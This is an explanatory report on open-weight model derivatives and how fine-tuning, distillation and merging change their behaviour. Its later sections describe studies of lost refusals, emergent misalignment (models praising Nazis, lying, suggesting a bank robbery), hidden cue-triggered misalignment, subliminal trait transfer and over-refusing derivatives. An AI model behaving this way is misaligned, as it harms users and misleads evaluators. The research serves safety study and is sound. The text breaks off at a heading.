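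To find the direction of change, they ranked the 20 most common licences. For each pair of licences between which models had moved, they noted the more common direction, then searched for the ranking that agreed with as many of these directions as possible. The best ranking agreed with 132 of 140 pairs and 84% of the individual changes. If the changes had been random, no ranking would have agreed with much more than half.

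Google's Gemma licence and Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 came first in the ranking, meaning that models tend to move away from them. MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, came later, as did several licences that require derivatives to keep the same open terms. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, such as producing sexually explicit content. Fine-tuners who replaced it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. One licence that forbids commercial use is an exception to the pattern, as it falls in the later half of the ranking.

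A new licence label doesn't cancel the developer's terms, though licences often fail to bind outsiders, and a person who downloads the derivative may never learn that the terms exist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and the habits of open-source developers outweigh the fear of legal action. This is possible, but their data would look much the same if many fine-tuners never considered the licence and their software filled in a default. One test would be whether licences change less often when people write the metadata by hand.

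In 85% of cases the derivative carried the same licence label as its parent model, whether or not its publisher followed the terms.

### Thinner documentation

A model card is the page where a model's maker describes its purpose, performance and risks. About 67% of the models on the site had one. When both a parent model and its child had cards, the parent's was on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that the training software adds them.

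A fine-tuner's card can reasonably be short and leave out what the parent's card already covers, but the parent's card describes the model before the change. If the fine-tuner's card is a template, users have little way of learning what the training altered without testing the model.

Information about training data has become scarcer too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that 79% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose makers had named their training data and made it available, compared with about 39% in 2025. For derivatives, the study counted only the data used to modify the model, so the decline does not only reflect base-model developers disclosing less.

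### Merges

Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their comparison of relatives because merges don't fit in a tree. They also found merges to be much rarer than other kinds of derivative. Download figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* support this. In its sample of 2,875 of the most downloaded models, those made by merging received 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the family trees on Hugging Face could join into one network. This seems unlikely as long as merging works only within a single base model's family, because such merges can't connect Qwen's tree to Llama's.

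### Which base models outsiders choose

Most new derivatives of prominent language models now descend from Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert and Brand counted models whose tags name a parent among the 1,500 they track. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to formats for running on personal computers. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

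Before Alibaba, Mistral and then Meta led. Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's for 44% in August 2024. Meta's share then fell to 11%. The company whose models outsiders modified most therefore changed twice in little more than two years.

This concentration gives Alibaba influence that its licence does not. If a Qwen model has a flaw that survives fine-tuning, it could reach most of the new language models that outsiders make. The 69% covers only the text-producing models that Lambert and Brand track. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

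Qwen's lead seems to come partly from the range of sizes Alibaba offers. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Outsiders can fine-tune models of that size cheaply. DeepSeek is strongest among very large models, with 47% of the downloads of tracked models above 250 billion weights. People use its models heavily, but comparatively few build on them.

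### Why Alibaba's count is twice Hugging Face's

Two totals for Qwen's derivatives appeared in August 2026, one about twice the other. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes the lower one from Hugging Face's August report. Alibaba gave the higher one in an emailed statement, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face had already published two totals of its own in March.

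| Who counted | When | Qwen derivatives | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | More than 113,000 | Derivatives in the Qwen family |
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | More than 200,000 | Every model that tags Qwen |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 | Derivatives on its own site |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | More than 300,000 | Not stated |

The March total depends heavily on the definition, and including every model that tags Qwen raises it by about 77%. If the same ratio held in August, the looser count would be about 268,000, not far below Alibaba's figure.

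Alibaba may also have counted models on other sites. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, published both totals and described the lower one as the number "on Hugging Face alone". Lambert and Brand name ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, as another place where people share open models. Without Alibaba's counting method, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from other sites.

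Hugging Face's narrower totals are more useful here because they are consistent with one another. According to the August report, people added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January to July, for a total of 38,000 to 45,000. The total rose by about 38,000 between the two reports, which fits that daily rate if the March figure describes the start of the year.

Alibaba's download figure raises the same difficulty. Rai reports that the company claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, and six months at that rate would come to about 920 million. Growth, downloads from other sites or a different way of counting could explain the difference.

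Even the narrower count doesn't settle which organization is a model's parent. The August report lists 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and ranks Unsloth third. Unsloth publishes quantized copies of other companies' models, many of them Qwen models, in a form that is easy to fine-tune. When someone fine-tunes one of the Qwen copies, the tag may name Unsloth as the parent even though Alibaba did nearly all the training.

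### Which descendants people download

Most published models are rarely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site had at least 200 downloads, and that these received 97.6% of all downloads. The other 55% of models received the remaining 2.4%. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, found that 1.5% of repositories, the folders in which people publish models, receive 99.2% of downloads.

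Downloads on Hugging Face are very concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 49.6% of downloads to a sample of 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site. The sample is made up of the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face stated in March that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads, which appears to be a misreading of the paper.

The study also recorded how each model in this sample was made. Fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models trained further on large amounts of general data received 16%, and quantized models received 4%, for a total of 41%. The outsiders' share is smaller, because many of these models are the original developers' own work, such as a version that a company trains to follow instructions.

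The share of downloads that goes to models two or more steps from their base is less clear. The study reports 7%, but its separate figures for models with a second round of changes are 7%, 5% and 4%, which add up to 16%, and it doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, most downloads go to base models and their direct descendants, which is consistent with the shallow family trees that Laufer and colleagues found.

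The most popular work by outsiders seems to be repackaging. Three groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, mostly convert other people's models into formats that run more efficiently, and together they received more than 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A converted copy is still more or less the model the developer trained.

Some heavily downloaded derivatives are meant to behave differently from the original models. An account called HauhauCS published a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B labeled "uncensored", a term makers use for models altered to refuse fewer requests. A Hugging Face listing from August 2026 shows 2.39 million beside it, apparently its number of downloads.

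### What the counts leave out

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A company can download gpt-oss-20b once and serve it to a million customers. Software may also download a model automatically without anyone using it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers run their tests. To limit such distortions, the study counted at most one download per user per day. For many comparisons, it also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

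OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, measures how much text they process. Lambert and Brand report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter by January 2026, without a comparable number of downloads. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, yet they had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten open models by August 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a general measure because it has a limited set of users and models. That objection is fair, but the two examples show that rankings by downloads and by use can differ greatly.

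The family trees are also incomplete. They include only the parents that makers name, so a fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b without the right tag looks like a new base model. Cursor's Composer 2, which descends from Kimi K2.5, would not appear at all because Cursor sells access to the model without publishing its weights. Neither would a law firm's private fine-tune or a model distilled from Claude.

The largest known omission from the counts above is models trained through fine-tuning services. OpenAI's customers alone have trained hundreds of thousands of these, more than the 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

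## Experiments on what fine-tuned models keep from their parent

A model's family tree shows which models it descends from, but not how much of their behavior it keeps. Researchers can measure this by fine-tuning a model and running the same test before and after. In many of these experiments, the fine-tuned model loses behavior that its maker meant to keep, and in some it gains behavior that nobody asked for.

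### Measuring retention

Retention is the child's score on a behavior divided by the parent's score on the same test:

R = child's score / parent's score

Suppose gpt-oss-20b declines 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and a version fine-tuned for legal drafting declines 76 of the same 100. The child's retention is its score divided by its parent's, which is 76/95, or 0.8. A retention of 1 means the score has not changed, and a retention above 1 means the child scored higher than its parent. Each behavior has its own retention, so the legal model might keep 80% of its parent's tendency to decline dangerous requests and nearly all of its grammatical accuracy.

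The retention ratio can make rare failures look harmless. If the parent answers 1 dangerous request in 100 and the child answers 5, retention is 95/99, or 0.96, even though the child gives five times as many dangerous answers. For behavior that should almost always be right, the number of failures matters as much as the ratio.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat from its published weights. They used popular general-purpose datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which are both sets of instructions, and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which trains a model to discuss images. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI forbid, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows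 how often an answer got the worst rating. Retention here is the share of answers without that rating after fine-tuning, divided by the share before.

| Model and training data | Worst-rated answers before | Worst-rated answers after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.84 |
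| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 0.81 |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama's worst-rated answers rose from 1 in 330 to about 53 in 330, so about 84% of its answers still avoided the worst rating. People can also remove a model's refusals deliberately and cheaply, but the losses in the table were unintended.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or data that teach a model to be helpful may make it more willing to help with anything. Llama gave more harmful answers when each training step changed the weights more or when the trainer used smaller batches of examples, and a careless fine-tuner could easily get these settings wrong. Requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among those consistently more affected than others.

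Models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also lose refusals when fine-tuned. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and, in a smaller set of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It used 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, none of them safety-related, so that the changes would reflect the fine-tuning alone. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3 model's unsafe-answer rate to 75.4%. The rates of two specially aligned versions rose from 0% to 59.6% and 85.7%, so their retention was 0.40 and 0.14. The trend was the same with Dolly and with the Qwen2.5 models. These figures are much worse than those from 2023, but the tests and settings differ, so they don't show that newer models are more fragile.

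The same 100 examples did far less damage to two skills that the models had learned earlier, one involving science questions and the other news articles. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a job will normally check whether it still does the job, and a model that has lost most of its refusals could pass that check.

### Bad code and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also produce behavior that the parent did not show. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and no warning about it. The users had not asked for insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment,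 meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

How often the fine-tuned model misbehaved depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had preregistered. The 6% is the better estimate, since choosing questions by their results inflates the rate.

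Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on secure code. These did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Other control models, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, also seemed normal. Since the original and educational examples both contained insecure code, the difference probably lies in whether the examples imply an assistant that harms users without telling them or one that does what they ask.

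The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. The copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but those trained on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

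Other models react less consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Because any fine-tuning can lower alignment a little, they also trained a secure-code version of each model for comparison. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one. The study included OpenAI's gpt-oss family, which was not among those five.

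Smaller models can also become misaligned, though insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for them. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and another measurement of 0% for the same model after training on insecure code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of about 17% to 35% across several models and fields, but rarely after training on sound data.

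Fine-tuning that misaligns a model can weaken one behavior much more than another, a difference that a single alignment score would hide. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data lowered the average alignment score of Llama-3.3-70B from 98.7 to 45.2, a retention of 0.46. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, a retention of 0.82.

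### Traits already present in the parent

The six thousand examples of bad code don't mention Nazis, so the misbehavior must have come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues looked for its source with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked those that became more active after training on wrong answers, then artificially raised or lowered their activity.

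The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned copies reduced the misbehavior. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters, good and bad, during its first stage of training. Acting more like a bad character is an easy way to fit thousands of examples of bad code or advice, but such a character behaves badly on other subjects too.

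Later work supports the idea that the parent matters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow training draws on internal patterns the model already has. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the parent's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned the child's answers would be afterwards.

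A fine-tuned model can inherit a tendency that its parent hardly ever shows. The developer's tests measure how the parent behaves, so they can miss such tendencies in its weights.

It is unclear whether a developer can reduce the risk by aligning the parent better. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out more aligned lost more alignment in the insecure-code training (r = −0.60). This may be partly because a high score has further to fall, and they accept that it may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned about as easily as the ordinary one.

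### Reversing misalignment or hiding it

A little further training can reduce emergent misalignment without fully reversing it. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o copy that had learned from insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

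A fine-tuner may also be able to stop before misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. But a fine-tuner who doesn't expect misalignment will not test for it at every stage.

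Dubiński and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on harmless data can leave the misalignment in place and make it harder to detect. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then look aligned on the usual questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked them to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

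Mixing the good and bad data together had a similar result. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions also requested a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the training data and 25.0% with 90%. The trigger doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

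Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational code used as a control is also misaligned if the question includes cues from the training prompts.

Measured retention therefore depends on which prompts the tester chooses. A derivative can score close to 1 on a standard test and still misbehave whenever a conversation resembles its training data. If someone fine-tunes a model on code and uses it for coding, such conversations are routine. Wang and colleagues measured recovery on 44 questions that did not imitate the training data, so their result does not rule out this kind of hidden misalignment.

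### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Emergent misalignment starts from visibly bad training examples, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data that look harmless, an effect they called subliminal learning. This work is the source of the case Turtel describes, in which a fondness for owls passed through numbers.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue 30,000 random sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that was not purely numerical and kept 10,000. A student, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trained on these numbers. A control student trained on numbers from a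 teacher that had no special instruction. Finally, both students answered questions such as which animal they liked best.

The Qwen2.5-7B students usually came to favor their teacher's animal, as Cloud and colleagues had found. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A program trained to tell the two kinds of number sequences apart did barely better than guessing, so a person checking the data probably wouldn't notice anything.

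Not every attempt worked. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote them. The intended effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none, even though its teacher and student were the same model.

Skills can pass in this way as well. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student starting from the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on those answers and became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. In a variant that trained only one part of the network, the gain was 32.5 points. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Cloud and colleagues had shown the same kind of transfer for misalignment, so a misaligned derivative could affect a relative that trains on its harmless-looking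 output.

### Why a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* reproduced this result with a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The student counted letters with 9.5% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary model's answers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize the theoretical explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let d be the small change in the teacher's weights that makes it love owls, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that pulls the student's outputs toward the teacher's changes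 the student's weights by

s ≈ η JᵀJd

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s ≈ η |Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompts are about, and usually moves toward it. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix is not J, and the overlap may be negative. The calculation does not determine the size of the effect, which may be why the effect is strong in Qwen and nearly absent in Ministral.

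Experiments on the models' internals are consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to one direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a teacher that had no special instruction produced transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a preference into slightly different numbers, which match only if the two models started out nearly the same.

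Tang and colleagues show that the requirement is not absolute. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model whose makers trained several versions from different starting weights or on the same data in a different order. In each experiment, they compared control students with students of a teacher that preferred a certain animal.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
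|---|---|---|
| They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row shows more transfer than chance, but the gains are far larger when teacher and student are the same model. The biggest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general. Pythia-160M also has about 130 times fewer weights than gpt-oss-20b, so the figures may not hold for models that people actually use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the use of adapters, but Tang and colleagues also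 found it in Pythia when they trained all of the model's weights.

Preferences pass more readily between unrelated models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In this form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the transfer was stronger than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. The probabilities include those for animal names, so the student can learn the preference more or less directly. When Tang and colleagues left the animal names out of the calculation, transfer dropped sharply. This kind of training requires the teacher's probabilities, which anyone can get from a model with open weights.

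### Relatedness between models

How closely two models are related affects what one can later learn from the other. Suppose one outsider fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b, and a second outsider trains another copy of gpt-oss-20b on the first model's answers about tax law. The second model could acquire a preference from the first that appears nowhere in those answers. A Mistral model trained on the same answers would learn the tax law and probably little else.

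Family trees based on weights leave out distilled models, but they still help predict the effects of distillation, because hidden transfer through ordinary text should be strongest between derivatives of the same base. About two thirds of new derivatives of prominent language models descend from Qwen, so outsiders who train on one another's output will often be working with relatives. However, the Qwen family contains many separately trained models, and only derivatives of the same one are close relatives for this purpose.

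No single number measures kinship between models the way relatedness does between bees. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights mattered more than sharing the order of the data. In OLMo, an open model family from a US research institute, students gained slightly more from a teacher that shared only the training data than from one that shared only the starting weights. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction, whereas relatedness between two worker bees is always the same in both. When learning from probabilities, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger version with up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

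### Published derivatives compared with their parents

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the parent, the training data and the control, so they can tell what caused a change but not how often such changes occur in models that outsiders make. Few people fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and those who train it on legal contracts may use quite different settings from a researcher's.

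Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, come closer to an answer by testing models that people had published on Hugging Face. They filtered about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models by keyword and documentation quality, then picked a varied set by hand. They compared eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from the Qwen3-1.7B family with the developer's own instruction-tuned model in each family. The tests covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning, each scored out of 100.

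On harmful requests, the eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 points below the reference. One of the eight is the raw Llama-3.2-1B from which Meta made the reference model, so it is not a descendant. The other seven lost an average of 3.1 points and a median of 2.0, ranging from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. The four Qwen models gained 0.7 points on average, but one, Sushi-Coder, lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. The model that gained 18.5 also did 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, and seems to have become more likely to refuse almost anything. All four Qwen models refused harmless requests more often than their parent, by an average of 20.1 points.

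These safety losses are much smaller than those in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. General knowledge and reasoning, by contrast, got worse in all 12 models, by more than 9 points on average in each family. The two skills that survived in the laboratory were narrower, and the published models had probably been trained on more than 100 examples.

A derivative's purpose poorly predicted its behavior. One Llama derivative, altered by its maker to refuse less, lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, far less than Sushi-Coder. Han and Takahashi also measured how closely each model's internal direction for refusing matched its parent's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The Llama models ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. A close match did not mean a small loss, since Sushi-Coder was close to 1 and had the largest overall loss of the four Qwen derivatives.

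Eleven descendants cannot represent the 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent on Hugging Face, especially since Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models and included some that their makers had altered on purpose. A random sample, weighted by downloads and tested with prompts that resemble each model's training data, would give a much better estimate, though it would still miss private models.

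Without such tests, a developer's own safety results can mislead people who use a derivative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers publish a safety card stating that its results apply only to that release, and that anyone who fine-tunes, distills or merges the model should test it again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation. If every step kept 90% of a behavior, a great-grandchild would keep 73%. But most of the experiments here measure a single step. The quick recovery Wang and colleagues saw also suggests that a later fine-tuner can sometimes restore what an earlier one lost.

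## Experiments on merging models

An outsider can merge models using only their weights, without access to their training data. The merged model can have a combination of skills that none of the original models had, but it may not keep their safety behavior.

### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Let θᵢ be the full list of weights of parent i and λᵢ the share that parent gets, with the shares adding up to 1. The merged model is

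θ = Σ λᵢθᵢ

Another version starts from the base model that the parents share. It takes the difference between each parent and the base, which engineers call a task vector, scales it and adds it to the base:

θ = θ_base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base)

Here the λᵢ can add up to any number. If they add up to 1, the two formulas give the same model.

Suppose a base model has only three weights, and two outsiders fine-tune it, one for German and one for law.

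| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| German parent | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Legal parent | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Average (λ = 0.5 each) | 1.2 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| Differences added in full (λ = 1 each) | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

Averaging keeps only half of the German parent's change to weight 1 and half of the legal parent's change to weight 2, so the child may be worse than each parent at that parent's specialty. Adding the differences in full keeps both changes. With either method, the changes to weight 3 partly cancel, because German training lowered it by 0.3 and legal training raised it by 0.1.

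*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to reduce such interference. TIES drops the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction of change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it would ignore the legal parent's 0.1 and set weight 3 to −1.3. DARE sets a random share p of each parent's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate. With p = 0.5, the German parent's change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8.

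### Why the parents need a common base

Averaging makes sense only if the weight at a given position has the same function in every parent model. Models trained separately rarely meet this condition, even if they have the same size and design. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn computes 6x if the weights are 2 and 3, and also if they are −2 and −3. Averaging these two models gives two weights of 0, so the merged model always outputs 0. Large networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, and separate training runs reach different ones. Fine-tuned versions of one base model all start from the same arrangement and usually stay close to it.

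Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, note that even models with a shared base become impractical to merge when long, divergent training has moved them far from that base. They add that there is no standard measure of whether two models are compatible.

An outsider can get around the restriction by stacking whole layers from different models without changing the weights within each layer. But a layer may then receive input unlike its training input, and the merged model often produces nonsense. In a test by Akiba and colleagues, a model stacked by a standard recipe solved none of 250 math problems.

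### A search that chooses the recipe

People used to find good values for λ by trial and error. Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used a search program instead. To make a model that could solve math problems in Japanese, they started with a Japanese model and two English math models, all descended from Mistral-7B.

The program chose what share of each parent's changes to keep and how heavily to weight them. It proposed a batch of recipes, scored the resulting models on 1,069 translated math problems and moved its next proposals toward the recipes that had done best. After 1,000 trials, Akiba and colleagues tested the best-scoring model on 250 other problems. They counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

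| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best parent | 30.0% |
| Best merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge with the recipe found by the search | 52.0% |
| The same merge, with layers from the Japanese parent added by a second search | 55.2% |

With 250 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain of 22 points over the best parent is far too large to be chance. The gain of about nine points over fine-tuning is less certain, and the difference between the two searched merges could easily be chance. Merging also preserved general ability in Japanese better than fine-tuning did. The merge that scored 52.0% on the problems scored 70.5 on a general test of Japanese, compared with 66.1 for the best parent and 55.9 for the fine-tuned model that had scored 43.2%.

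The search found weights that added up to nearly 2, so the best recipe amplified the parents' changes rather than simply averaging them. The recipe also drew on work that Sakana AI could not have repeated. The makers of the math models had not published their training data, and the Japanese model was itself built from a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which Akiba and colleagues estimated took more than 10,000 chip-hours.

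The search still needed a person to pick suitable parent models. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

### Merging over many generations

M2N2, the successor that Abrantes and colleagues built at Sakana AI, allows merged models to be merged again. It keeps an archive of models, 15 in the main language experiment. At each step it takes two of them, cuts both lists of weights at the same randomly chosen point, and mixes the parts before and after the cut in opposite proportions. If the resulting model is better than the worst one in the archive, it joins the archive.

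Each test question has a fixed number of points, split among the models that answer it correctly. A model that solves a question alone gets all of its points, which keeps unusual specialists in the archive. The program also picks a second parent that does well on questions the first parent gets wrong.

The experiment combined WizardMath, a math model, with AgentEvol, a model that can shop on a simulated website. Both are based on Llama-2-7B. The main baseline was a search like the one Akiba and colleagues used, which set one mixing ratio for each of the 32 layers.

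| Model | Math | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Search over one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 scored 14 points higher than the older kind of search, but most of that gain came from merging repeatedly, since a plain genetic algorithm also reached 60.1. Without the choice of mates, the average was 63.0, which differs from the full method's average by less than the variation between runs, although Abrantes and colleagues call that choice crucial. The merged model retained 98% of AgentEvol's shopping score but only 54% of WizardMath's math score, so it is a compromise between its parents and does not have the full skills of both.

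Each method took about a day on four H100 chips, or less than $200 at $2 per chip-hour. Many individuals could afford that.

Both of Sakana AI's searches scored candidates only on the tasks the researchers wanted the merged model to do. A candidate that solved a few more math problems but refused half as often as its parents would still have ranked higher.

### What merging does to refusals

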